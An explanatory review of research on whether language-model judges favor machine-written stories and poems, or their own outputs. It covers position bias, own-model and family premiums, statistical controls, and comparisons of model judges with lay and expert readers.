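# Do language-model judges favor machine-written fiction and their own outputs?

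## What is a model judge, and what counts as favoring machine writing?

A model judge is a language model that grades a text or picks the better of two. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use model judges to rank rival systems, to select training data and to supply the reward when training a new model. In research on machine-written stories and poems, model judges often stand in for human readers.

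Other language models write much of the text these judges grade, and sometimes the judge wrote it itself. A judge that favors such text for reasons no reader shares would distort the rankings, and a writing model trained on its verdicts could learn the same preference. Researchers disagree about how much this happens. They disagree partly about the facts, but also in good part because they use one name for different measurements.

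Model judges are attractive for fiction because fiction has no answer key. A program can check a math answer or run a piece of code, but two writers can turn the same prompt into very different stories that are both good. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out that expert readers with a structured rubric give reliable verdicts, but they cost too much to use at the scale models produce text.

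The missing answer key also makes the judge's task harder. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judge configurations on long documents. When the task was to check a final answer, supplying a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. For creative writing, the researchers had no suitable reference, and judges given a plain prompt matched human preferences in 51% to 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In a test by Fein and colleagues on short stories from Reddit, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers' votes on 73% of pairs, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. People wrote both stories in every pair, so these figures measure only how often judges agree with readers about human fiction.

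### Scores and choices

A model judge can score one text at a time. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a short story and the definition of one quality, such as surprise or originality. The model had to return a whole-number score from 1 to 5, a justification of at most 30 words and a short supporting excerpt. Each of the eleven qualities had its own request, because in early trials a single request for all eleven produced correlated scores. The judging was blind, meaning that the model was not told who had written the story.

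In the other common format, the judge chooses between two texts. Fein and colleagues showed each judge two unlabeled stories, A and B, and asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. They then swapped the stories and averaged the results over the two orders. The swap matters because many judges lean toward whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, which is called position bias. On the creative-writing pairs of Chen, Dong and colleagues, swapping the order reversed GPT-4o-mini's preference in 78.7% of cases, GPT-5.2's in 46.0%, and Kimi-K2.6's in only 10.6%.

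Some of these reversals could be indecision. Suppose a judge has a settled favorite in each pair but picks it only with probability p each time it sees the pair. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this ceiling as a test. Its judges, all open-weight models (anyone can download them) working on general chat prompts, reversed on 55.4% of pairs overall, and the Gemma 2 judges reversed on 78.8%. Indecision of this kind cannot produce rates above 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first text with probability q would reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the Gemma 2 rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

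Showing each pair in both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for a preference, but the bias still pulls the measured share toward 50%. A judge that always picks the first text will choose the machine-written one half the time. If a judge would choose the machine text in 80% of pairs based on content, but position decides half of all pairs, its measured share is 65%. Researchers differ in how they combine the two verdicts when they conflict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) records a tie when the judge names a different winner in each order, and keeps the decisive verdict when the other is a tie.

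Scoring one text at a time does not entirely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when judges grade with a rubric, the order in which the prompt lists the score options also shifts the grades. It proposes rotating the order and averaging the grades.

### Three claims under one name

"Model judges favor machine writing" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

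- **Machine-text preference** is a judge's tendency to rate machine-written text above comparable human-written text, whichever model wrote it.
- **The own-model premium** is the extra favor that a judge shows its own model's text, beyond that text's appeal to all judges and beyond the judge's general leaning. The literature calls it self-preference.
- **The family premium** is the same extra favor toward other models from the judge's developer or lineage, as when one Qwen model judges another.

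Researchers do not always distinguish these claims. Tutone and colleagues describe their judge's preference for machine stories as a self-preference bias, but the judge was a Llama model, and the machine stories came from five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Because no story came from the judge or its developer, the design can support only the broadest claim, machine-text preference.

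### Why a raw gap is not enough

Suppose a judge gives machine stories an average of 4.8 and human stories 4.3. The judge could be favoring machine writing, but the machine stories may also have been better, or the judge may prefer longer stories. In the Reddit data of Fein and colleagues, readers preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs before the researchers removed pairs to even this out. A small judge that they trained without this step chose the longer story in most cases. If one group of texts is longer than the other, a judge that prefers length will appear to favor that group's authors. Length does not always matter, though. When *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) added a control for length to its estimates of own-model and family bias, the estimates hardly changed.

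The human and machine texts may also have been written from different prompts. Tutone and colleagues used one set of 100 prompts for the human stories and another for the machine stories. They took existing human stories from Reddit, but told the models to write between 200 and 500 words. A raw gap between the two groups' scores therefore combines any effect of authorship with any effects of the prompts and the length rule. Human ratings of the same 200 stories help, because the readers were comparing the same two groups, but they don't show how the judge would have scored a human and a machine story written from the same premise.

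Comparing a judge's ratings of its own text with its ratings of rivals' text confuses bias with writing quality. An unbiased judge will rate its own text higher if its model writes better. A judge whose model writes badly can rate its own text below its rivals' and still be scoring it too generously. Awuni and colleagues measured the size of this error across model families. The results of this comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength as writers, making Qwen 2.5 look strongly biased and Yi 1.5 almost neutral. When they instead compared how different judges rated the same writer, the two families showed about the same bias.

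### The two-way model

That comparison has a simple general form. Let several models each write texts, and let the same models each choose between those texts and human ones. For every combination of writer and judge, record how often the judge chose the machine text. Then split each share into parts:

share chosen = overall mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium

The writer effect is how much a model's text appeals to all judges, and the judge effect is how readily a judge picks machine text from any source. The premium applies only when the writer and judge are the same model. Real data also leave a remainder that none of these terms explains. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses this statistical model to re-analyze a published experiment on product, paper and film descriptions.

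In this invented example with three models, each number is the share of trials in which the judge chose the machine text over a human one.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Writer B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Writer C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The diagonal cells, where a model judges its own writing, are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.70. The other six cells have a mean of 0.60. The own-model premium is the difference, 0.10. This subtraction is enough because each writer and each judge appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so their overall effects cancel. If judge B favored all machine text more, raising its whole column by 0.06, both means would rise by 0.02 and the premium would stay at 0.10.

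All three columns have the same average, so the judge effects are zero. Without the premium, every judge's share for writer A's text is 0.10 higher than for writer B's, and its share for writer C's is 0.10 lower than for B's. With a baseline of 0.60, the overall mean without the premium, these values reproduce every cell exactly. For example, judge A's share for its own text is 0.60 (baseline) + 0.10 (writer) + 0 (judge) + 0.10 (premium) = 0.80.

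In the same table, judges A and C both give their own model a boost of 0.10. Comparing how often a judge chooses its own text with how often it chooses its rivals' is a natural check, but it confuses this boost with differences in how well the models write. Judge A chose its own text at 0.80 and its rivals' at an average of 0.55, which looks like a bias of 0.25. Judge C chose its own at 0.60 and its rivals' at 0.65, which looks like a slight bias against its own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions nearer the top than the other judges did. Judges whose answers ranked among the weakest also placed their own answers higher than the other judges did.

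Across the table, the judges chose machine text 63% of the time. This overall preference and the premium could each exist without the other. If every cell were 0.30 lower, the judges would choose human text two times in three, but the premium would still be 0.10. If the diagonal cells equaled what the writer and judge effects predict, there would be no premium, but the judges would still choose machine text 60% of the time.

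Small tables also limit what anyone can conclude. Żatuchin tests a premium by shuffling the labels that say which judge counts as "self" for each writer, then counting how often a shuffled table gives a premium at least as large as the real one. With three judges, there are only six possible labelings. The true labeling in the invented table gives the largest premium of the six, but the probability of that happening by luck is still 1 in 6, far above the usual threshold of 1 in 20. With five models there are 120 labelings, so the lowest possible probability is 1 in 120.

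Estimating the family premium requires another term, for cells in which the writer and judge are different models from the same developer. Omitting it can bias the own-model premium downward, because if judges also favor models from their own developer, those cells raise the off-diagonal mean with which the diagonal is compared. Awuni and colleagues avoid mixing the two premiums by never showing a judge its own output.

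The model measures a premium but does not explain it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects that most existing measurements do not separate style from quality, which are intertwined in generated text. A judge's scores for its own outputs would look the same whether it was responding to a familiar turn of phrase or to a merit that other judges missed.

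### Perplexity and post-training

One proposed explanation is that judges reward text that they find easy to predict. The standard measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Tutone and colleagues give the usual formula for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln P(token, given all earlier tokens) )

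If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative logarithms are ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2, which average 2 ln 2. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it had predicted every token with certainty.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same story can have low perplexity for one judge and high perplexity for another. A preference for low perplexity could therefore, in principle, explain all three claims. If machine prose is easier for models in general to predict, judges that reward predictability would favor machine text. If each model predicts its own prose most easily and its relatives' prose next most easily, these judges would also show the two premiums.

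Another candidate is post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, into an assistant. Developers have the model imitate example answers, then adjust it toward answers that are preferred or earn higher rewards. The preferences may come from people or, more cheaply, from another language model. Post-training shapes how a model writes and presumably also what it approves of when it judges, so models with similar post-training could share a taste without any of them favoring itself. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) singles out post-training data and response style as the two factors to work on to reduce self-preference.

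### When a preference is warranted

A preference is warranted when an independent standard confirms it. The idea comes from work by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who separate "legitimate" from "harmful" self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. They show a judge its own answer and another answer to the same problem, exactly one of which is right, and see which it picks. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer to a competition math problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. Its self-preference was mostly warranted because its answers were mostly right, but when its own answer was wrong and the other right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

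Even a positive own-model premium can be warranted. If a model is the only one to solve a hard problem and the only one to recognize the solution as correct, it will rightly rate its answer higher than the other judges do. The two-way model removes only quality as judged by the panel, which can differ from actual quality.

For fiction, the independent standard has to be readers, mainly experts and lay readers. Expert readers include professional writers, critics and people with graduate training in creative writing. Lay readers may be paid raters, volunteers or the Reddit users whose votes Fein and colleagues collected. The two groups disagree, sometimes about the same passages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a master's degree in writing strongly preferred human prose, while college-educated general readers rated the machine's prose higher.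 *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) traces such conflicts to the different features each group values. A judge's preference for a machine story may therefore be warranted by one group's standard but not by the other's.

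## Do model judges score machine-written stories above human ones?

Model judges usually score stories by recent chatbots above human stories. Readers sometimes prefer the machine stories too. Whether the judges favor them by a larger margin than readers of the same stories do depends a good deal on which readers the researchers asked.

### Full marks for machine stories

Tutone and colleagues made this comparison in August 2026. They drew 100 human stories at random from WritingPrompts, a dataset of story prompts and replies from the Reddit forum of the same name. Five models released in 2025 wrote 20 stories each: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers used a website to collect 441 ratings from 115 readers, an average of 2.2 per story. The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored every story three times. Both the readers and the model judged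 blind, rating the same eleven qualities on a 1-to-5 scale.

The table gives the average scores for human and machine stories, with the largest of the judge's gaps at the top.

| Quality | Readers: human → machine | Readers' gap | Judge: human → machine | Judge's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 → 3.18 | +0.15 | 4.20 → 4.90 | +0.70 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 → 3.23 | +0.19 | 4.34 → 4.98 | +0.64 |
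| Fluency | 3.44 → 3.63 | +0.19 | 4.43 → 5.00 | +0.57 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 → 3.50 | +0.23 | 4.42 → 4.97 | +0.55 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 → 3.12 | +0.09 | 3.53 → 4.07 | +0.54 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 → 3.48 | +0.16 | 4.61 → 5.00 | +0.39 |
| Value | 2.90 → 3.08 | +0.18 | 4.65 → 5.00 | +0.35 |
| Originality | 3.13 → 3.18 | +0.05 | 4.68 → 5.00 | +0.32 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 → 3.54 | +0.37 | 4.86 → 5.00 | +0.14 |
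| Surprise | 3.20 → 3.07 | −0.13 | 4.77 → 4.90 | +0.13 |
| Creativity (overall) | 3.16 → 3.27 | +0.11 | 4.90 → 5.00 | +0.10 |

The readers rated the machine stories slightly higher on average than the human ones on ten of the eleven qualities, but only the gaps in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge's gaps were significant on all eleven qualities and averaged 0.40 points, compared with 0.14 for the readers. The judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 on six of the qualities, including originality and overall creativity.

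The count of significant differences, two for the readers and eleven for the judge, overstates the contrast between them. Whether a gap is significant depends on its size and on how much the scores vary. The judge's scores bunched near the top of the scale, so even a tiny gap could be significant. Readers' scores varied much more, and each story had only about two readers. On overall creativity, the readers' gap was 0.11 and the judge's was 0.10, yet only the judge's was significant. On elaboration, the readers favored machine stories by more than the judge did.

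A fairer test compares the judge's gap directly with the readers' gap. For novelty, the judge's gap is 0.55 larger. The four averages have standard errors of 0.09, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.04, which combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to about 0.17, so the difference is more than three times its standard error. The difference is also more than twice its standard error for flexibility, fluency and authenticity, but not for the other seven qualities. This check is rough because it treats the readers' and the judge's averages as independent, although both come from the same stories. It still suggests that the judge favored machine stories more than the readers did on some qualities.

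The scale's maximum of 5 could also be hiding a larger preference. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so the gap could not have been larger than 0.10. The maximum also limited the gap on the other five qualities for which every machine story got full marks. When a judge gives every machine story a 5, its scores can't be used to choose the best one.

### Problems with the Reddit comparison

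The human and machine stories came from different prompts, and Tutone and colleagues do not report matching the two groups on length. Without the lengths, it is hard to say which group would have benefited if the judges preferred longer stories.

The usefulness scores are particularly hard to interpret. Usefulness was defined as whether the text is a valid response to the prompt, but the judge received only the story, the definition and general instructions, not the prompt itself. Under those instructions, it was supposed to give a 3 when a text was too ambiguous to judge. The judge gave both groups their lowest scores on usefulness, as one might expect if it often gave a 3 because it could not tell whether the story fit the prompt.

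Translation is a bigger worry for the readers' ratings. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both English and Italian. The five models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the five, translated the human ones, so anyone who read a Reddit story in Italian read a model's wording of a human plot. If the judge read the English versions, this could have made the human and machine stories seem more alike to the readers than to the judge. The website recorded the language of each session, so the ratings should be separable by language, but the published averages combine them.

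Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge and the readers ranked the human stories in a similar order. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, compared with 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' scores were noisy because each averaged about two ratings, so even a very good judge would have had modest correlations. The near-zero figure for surprise still stands out, because other qualities had higher correlations with equally few ratings.

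The judge may also have understood creativity differently than readers did. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings of qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores, and not at all with surprise. Its scores for all eleven qualities also tended to be lower for stories that were harder to predict. But when most stories score 5 for both creativity and elaboration, a few lower scores can determine the correlation, so I would not put much weight on the apparent difference in how the judge and readers understood creativity.

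### Lay readers and experts

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found a much larger gap. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write a creative story of at most five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After removing unusually short and long stories, they had 431 left.

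Three groups rated the stories without being told who wrote them. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience. Ninety-six people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, rated a subset of 273 stories, with five ratings per story. The model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table shows how much higher each group scored the machine stories, on a five-point scale.

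| Quality | Experts | Lay readers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | −1.25 | +1.19 | +1.85 |
| Originality | −1.26 | +0.99 | +1.89 |
| Surprise | −1.52 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Effectiveness | −1.70 | +0.63 | +1.28 |

If lay readers are the standard, the model judges favored the right group of stories but exaggerated the difference. The gap in lay readers' creativity scores was about two-thirds as large as the gap in the judges' scores. If the experts are the standard, the judges favored the wrong group, and their gap differed from the experts' by a total of 3.1 points. The expert panel had only two members, neither a professional writer, but they agreed with each other fairly well.

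Some of the stories came from models made by the judges' own developers, but too few to explain the result. No more than four of the 60 models came from any one judge's developer. Even if a judge had added four points, the most the scale allows, to every story by those models, the average for machine stories would have risen by less than 0.3. Most of the 1.85-point gap must come from how the judges scored other developers' models or the human stories.

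The human writers were not professionals either. They were UK residents on Prolific, and some wrote very little. One of the human stories that the experts rated most creative is three short sentences about a man coping with despair. The machine stories were longer and more ornate, since the limit was five sentences rather than a word count. They were also more alike. The phrases "in the heart of the" and "in the heart of a" appeared 53 times in the machine stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice.

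Ismayilzada and colleagues used regression to test which features of the stories predicted their creativity ratings. The experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed more from that of other stories about the same cue words (a coefficient of 0.56), while the lay readers and the model judges gave such stories lower ratings (−0.32 and −0.58). The lay readers and the model judges gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words (0.37 and 0.42), which had little effect on the experts' ratings. The researchers conclude that untrained readers can mistake complex language for creativity.

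That may be right, but the regression doesn't establish it, because it pools human and machine stories without a term for who wrote each one. Machine stories had more distinct words and resembled each other more, so a judge that favored them for any reason would have led to much the same coefficients. Running the regression separately on human and machine stories would show whether the judges also preferred stories with more distinct words within each group.

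The judges identified whether the author was human or machine with 71% accuracy, compared with 81% for the lay readers and 94% for the experts. Better recognition of machine writing therefore seems unlikely to explain why the judges favored machine stories more than the lay readers did.

The lay readers strongly preferred the machine stories, whereas readers in the Reddit study preferred them only slightly. The human stories may account for much of this difference. People who post on a writing forum choose to write fiction and can write as much as they like, while paid participants with a five-sentence limit have less reason to try hard and less room to develop an idea. The Italian translations may also have weakened the preference for machine stories in the Reddit study. Neither team tested these explanations.

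Lay readers do not necessarily prefer stories by better human writers, though. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) used ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o extracted each story's premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from it without access to the original. Human raters who did not know the source found the machine stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. The experiment had only ten pairs and no model judge, but it avoided the mismatched prompts and lengths of the Reddit comparison. The result also complicates the idea of a warranted preference. If a reader can enjoy a machine story more and still find it kitschy, a judge's high score could be right about enjoyment and wrong about literary merit.

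### Professional writers and older models

The widest gap in favor of human stories comes from a comparison with professional writers. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) took 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a new story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts until each was within 200 words of the original.

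Ten experts, including creative-writing teachers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees, applied 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as pacing, character development and originality of thought. Three experts assessed each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. When the experts ranked the four stories in each group, they put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time.

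The researchers then asked the same three models to apply the tests. They measured agreement with the experts' majority verdict using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The averages were 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude.

These figures show that the judges missed a very large difference between the *New Yorker* stories and the machine stories. On the test for rhetorical complexity, which asks in part whether a story has subtext, the experts passed the *New Yorker* stories 88.9% of the time and the machine stories between 2.8% and 11.1% of the time. A judge that simply passed the *New Yorker* stories and failed the rest would have agreed closely with the experts, but the three judges' kappas were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02. Kappas this low cannot show whether the judges favored the machine stories, because a judge that passed every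 story would also have a kappa of zero.

All three models are now several generations old, both as writers and as judges. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling assistant developed with writers, describes how quickly machine writing has changed. It cites a later blind experiment in which judges with graduate training in writing found that models fine-tuned on particular authors' work imitated them successfully. The *New Yorker* result is therefore best taken as evidence of what a judge can miss, not as an estimate of today's quality gap.

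Judges' preferences also depend on which model wrote the story. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) used two small open models, Beluga-13B and Mistral-7B, to score stories written from Reddit prompts on six qualities. Both judges favored stories by five newer models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, over human ones. Averaged over the six qualities, the newer models' stories scored between 3.83 and 4.08, while the human stories scored 3.42 and 3.46. But stories by GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored only 2.63 and 2.64, so the judges were not rewarding machine authorship in general but something in the newer models' stories that GPT-2's lacked.

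It is unclear how much of this preference was warranted, because people never rated the newer stories. Chhun and colleagues used the judges' scores as a substitute for human ratings because the judges had done well on an older set of stories that people had rated. On that set, Beluga-13B's ranking of the writing systems had an average correlation of 0.70 with readers' rankings, close to the 0.73 for an individual reader. For single stories, the correlation was only 0.25.

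That check does not settle the matter because the older set came from models of roughly GPT-2's generation. A judge can agree with readers that clumsy stories are worse than competent ones and still misjudge a polished machine story against a human one. The researchers' conclusion that the newer models write short stories at least as well as people depends on the judges not preferring machine text. Ruling out that preference would require ratings from readers.

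### Do some judges favor machine text less?

Model judges differ in how well they match readers, so they may also differ in how much they prefer machine text. The most direct comparison is *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025). The researchers took 100 single-sentence literary texts from Persian websites, mostly by ordinary people, and had GPT-3.5 write another 100 on the same five themes: love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. Two people scored all 200 texts for originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration, and the researchers compared their scores with those of two model judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

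They report that GPT-4o tended to score the machine texts higher than the human ones, and they chose Claude as their judge because it agreed better with the human raters. They do not say how large the preference was. Because OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o could have been favoring text from a related model instead of machine text in general.

In the published agreement figures, Claude's advantage over GPT-4o comes mostly from one quality, the fluency of the human texts. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which shows how close two sets of scores are and has a maximum of 1. On the machine texts, the averages over the four qualities were similar, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Claude. On the human texts, the averages were 0.39 and 0.52, but nearly all of that difference came from fluency, where GPT-4o scored −0.26 and Claude 0.39. On the other three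 qualities, GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.57. The fluency of the human texts was difficult to judge, since even the two human raters reached only 0.42 on it.

Claude models in general do not seem to be exempt from the preference for machine-written stories. A Claude model was one of the three judges that scored the five-sentence stories for Ismayilzada and colleagues, and the judges' quality ratings agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Agreement would have been much lower if one judge had favored human stories while the other two strongly favored machine stories.

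Some recent model judges agree with human readers more closely than older or smaller ones do. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people and three models rated 200 stories. Gemini-3-Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the human ratings, about as good as a typical human rater's correlation with the median of the other two (0.40). Selene and Prometheus, two open models built for evaluation, had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30.

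A model's accuracy as a judge doesn't depend only on its size. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on reader reviews, that matched human ratings of book-length stories better than GPT-4o did. The survey also covers an experiment on psychological depth in which the correlation between model judges and readers averaged 0.51 but reached 0.68 for empathy, so a judge can be much more reliable on one quality than on another.

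High agreement with readers on a mixed set of stories does not rule out a preference for machine text, however, especially when the set contains few human stories. If a judge scored stories exactly as readers do but added one point to every machine story, its correlation with readers would be perfect within each group, but it would still favor machine stories. To detect this, researchers need to compare the judge's gap between machine and human scores with the readers' gap, as the Reddit and five-sentence studies allow.

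The main gap in the evidence therefore concerns current judges. Llama 3.3 is older than all five models whose Reddit stories it scored, and Tutone and colleagues say limited computing resources kept them from testing judges such as GPT-5 or Claude 4. Weaker judges might give more credit for polished prose, in which case stronger judges would show a smaller preference for machine-written stories. But newer judges have had more training on machine-written text, which could make the preference larger. I don't think the existing results favor either guess.

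### Scores and choices can disagree

All the story studies above had judges assess one text at a time. The results can look very different when a judge must choose between two texts, even if its assessment of each text is the same.

The Reddit study's average creativity scores, 5.00 for machine stories and 4.90 for human ones, are compatible with a strong preference for either side when a judge has to choose between two stories. Suppose a judge gives all 100 machine stories a 5, 90 human stories a 5 and the other ten human stories a 4, which reproduces those averages. If each human story is then paired with a machine story, the judge will choose the machine story in the ten pairs where the scores differ. In the other 90, its choice will depend on differences too small to change a whole-number score. If it finds the machine story very slightly better every time, it will choose machine text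 in 100% of all pairs. If it breaks ties at random, it will choose machine text in about 55%. If it slightly prefers the human story whenever the scores are tied, the figure falls to 10%.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) shows how large the preference can look in head-to-head comparisons, which can reveal more extreme gaps than averages on a five-point scale. The texts were scientific literature reviews, not fiction, but the comparison with experts is similar. Experts ranked the human-written drafts first. A Qwen judge's choices gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall utility, while GPT-5.2's drafts received 2490. Elo ratings turn wins and losses into a single scale, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A lead of 2,180 points means that the judge would almost never choose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2.

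Forced choices don't always favor the machine, though. In an experiment based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, the machine text won 49.4% and 54.5% of blind choices. Position bias could be masking a modest preference, but it could mask one as strong as the Qwen judge's only if position decided nearly every pair. Asking for choices instead of scores therefore doesn't alone explain why some studies find a strong preference for machine text and others find almost none. The texts and judges also differed, and separating these causes would require the same judges to both score the same stories and choose between them.

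## How do model judges treat machine-written poems?

Model judges do not always favor machine-written poems. Few researchers have had a model judge score human and machine poems together. In the main experiment of this kind, the judge rated the human poems much higher, as experts also did. However, the experiment used only one model judge, which recognized many of the human poems. Two other studies seem to contradict each other about how well models judge poetry, but neither compares machine poems with human ones.

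### A judge that favored human poems

For *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) collected 203 English poems in seven fixed forms, such as ballads, sonnets and villanelles, from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. The poems date from the 1800s to the present and include famous and little-known works. The researchers then had 30 models write a poem matching each one's form and theme, which avoids the mismatched prompts of the Reddit story comparison.

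Gemini 2.5 Pro read every poem with its prompt but without the author's name. It then rated its agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including that the poem was good and that a human had written it. Seven experts, including professional poets and literature researchers, rated the same statements for 58 of the poems, 13 of them by humans. The table gives average overall quality scores for the human poets and the five models whose poems both the judge and the experts rated.

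| Author | Judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human poets | 4.22 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.11 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 2.97 | 1.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.13 |

The judge scored the human poems 1.20 points above the average for the five models, and the experts scored them 1.31 points above it. The judge gave the humans and all five models higher scores than the experts did, but the gap was only about 0.1 points larger for the machine poems. A difference that small means little because the experts read only a sample of the poems.

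The judge's preference for human poems was therefore warranted by the experts' standard. Lay readers might disagree, since they rated machine poems above human ones in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* and in *Beauty Is Human* (2026).

Gemini, the judge, showed at most a slight preference for its own poems. It rated them 0.11 points above the average for the other four models' poems, while the experts rated them 0.07 points below. The experts read fewer than ten poems per model on average, so this difference could easily be chance.

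### Did the judge know the poems?

Even with the names removed, Gemini recognized 80 of the 203 human poems, either reciting the original or identifying the poet's style. The judging was therefore not fully blind, and Gemini may have given these poems credit for their reputation.

Recognition of particular poems cannot explain the whole gap. Even if Gemini gave all 80 recognized poems a 5, the highest possible score, the other 123 would have to average 3.71 to produce the overall 4.22, and the best model's poems averaged only 3.20. The experts also preferred the human poems, although they recognized only one of their 13.

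Gemini could usually tell that a person had written a poem even when it couldn't name the poet. When rating the statement that a human wrote the poem, it gave human poems an average of 4.28 and poems from each of the seven main models an average of no more than 1.86. If Gemini favors poems it believes are human, that preference would raise its scores for human poems whether or not it recognized them.

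A model judge can't always tell whether a poem was written by a machine, at least when the poem is very short. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, asked xAI's Grok to sort prize-winning human haiku from haiku by six models. Grok labeled every haiku by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and StableLM as human. It did not score the poems for quality, so the experiment doesn't show which ones it favored. But poems like these would make a good test of favoritism, because a judge that can't tell the two groups apart can't reward one group for its authorship.

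### Would another judge have agreed?

Li and colleagues chose Gemini partly because its rate of agreement with the experts in a pilot study was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 for GPT-4o. A judge chosen for agreeing with experts who prefer human poems is likely to prefer human poems too, so Gemini's result may not be typical.

The pilot also suggests that the other two candidates preferred human poems much less than Gemini did, if at all. Li and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the quality scores was 0.63 for Gemini, 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.22 for GPT-4o. These figures appear to measure the spread between the average scores of eight authors (the human poets and seven models), because Gemini's figure equals the standard deviation of its eight averages. If so, the gap between the human poets and the seven models can't exceed the standard deviation times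 the square root of 8, which is about 0.57 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Gemini's gap was 1.39 points.

These limits show why one judge's preference for human poems should not be generalized to all judges. But they are not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o favored machine poems, because a judge that gives nearly every poem a 4 will have only a small gap between its scores for human and machine poems, whichever it favors.

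The choice of human writers may matter as much as the choice of judge. In the Persian study by Tourajmehr and colleagues, where most of the human writers were ordinary people, GPT-4o tended to score machine texts above human ones. Li and colleagues took their human poems from two literary organizations' collections. No one has yet had the same judges compare machine poems with both ordinary people's poems and poems from literary collections.

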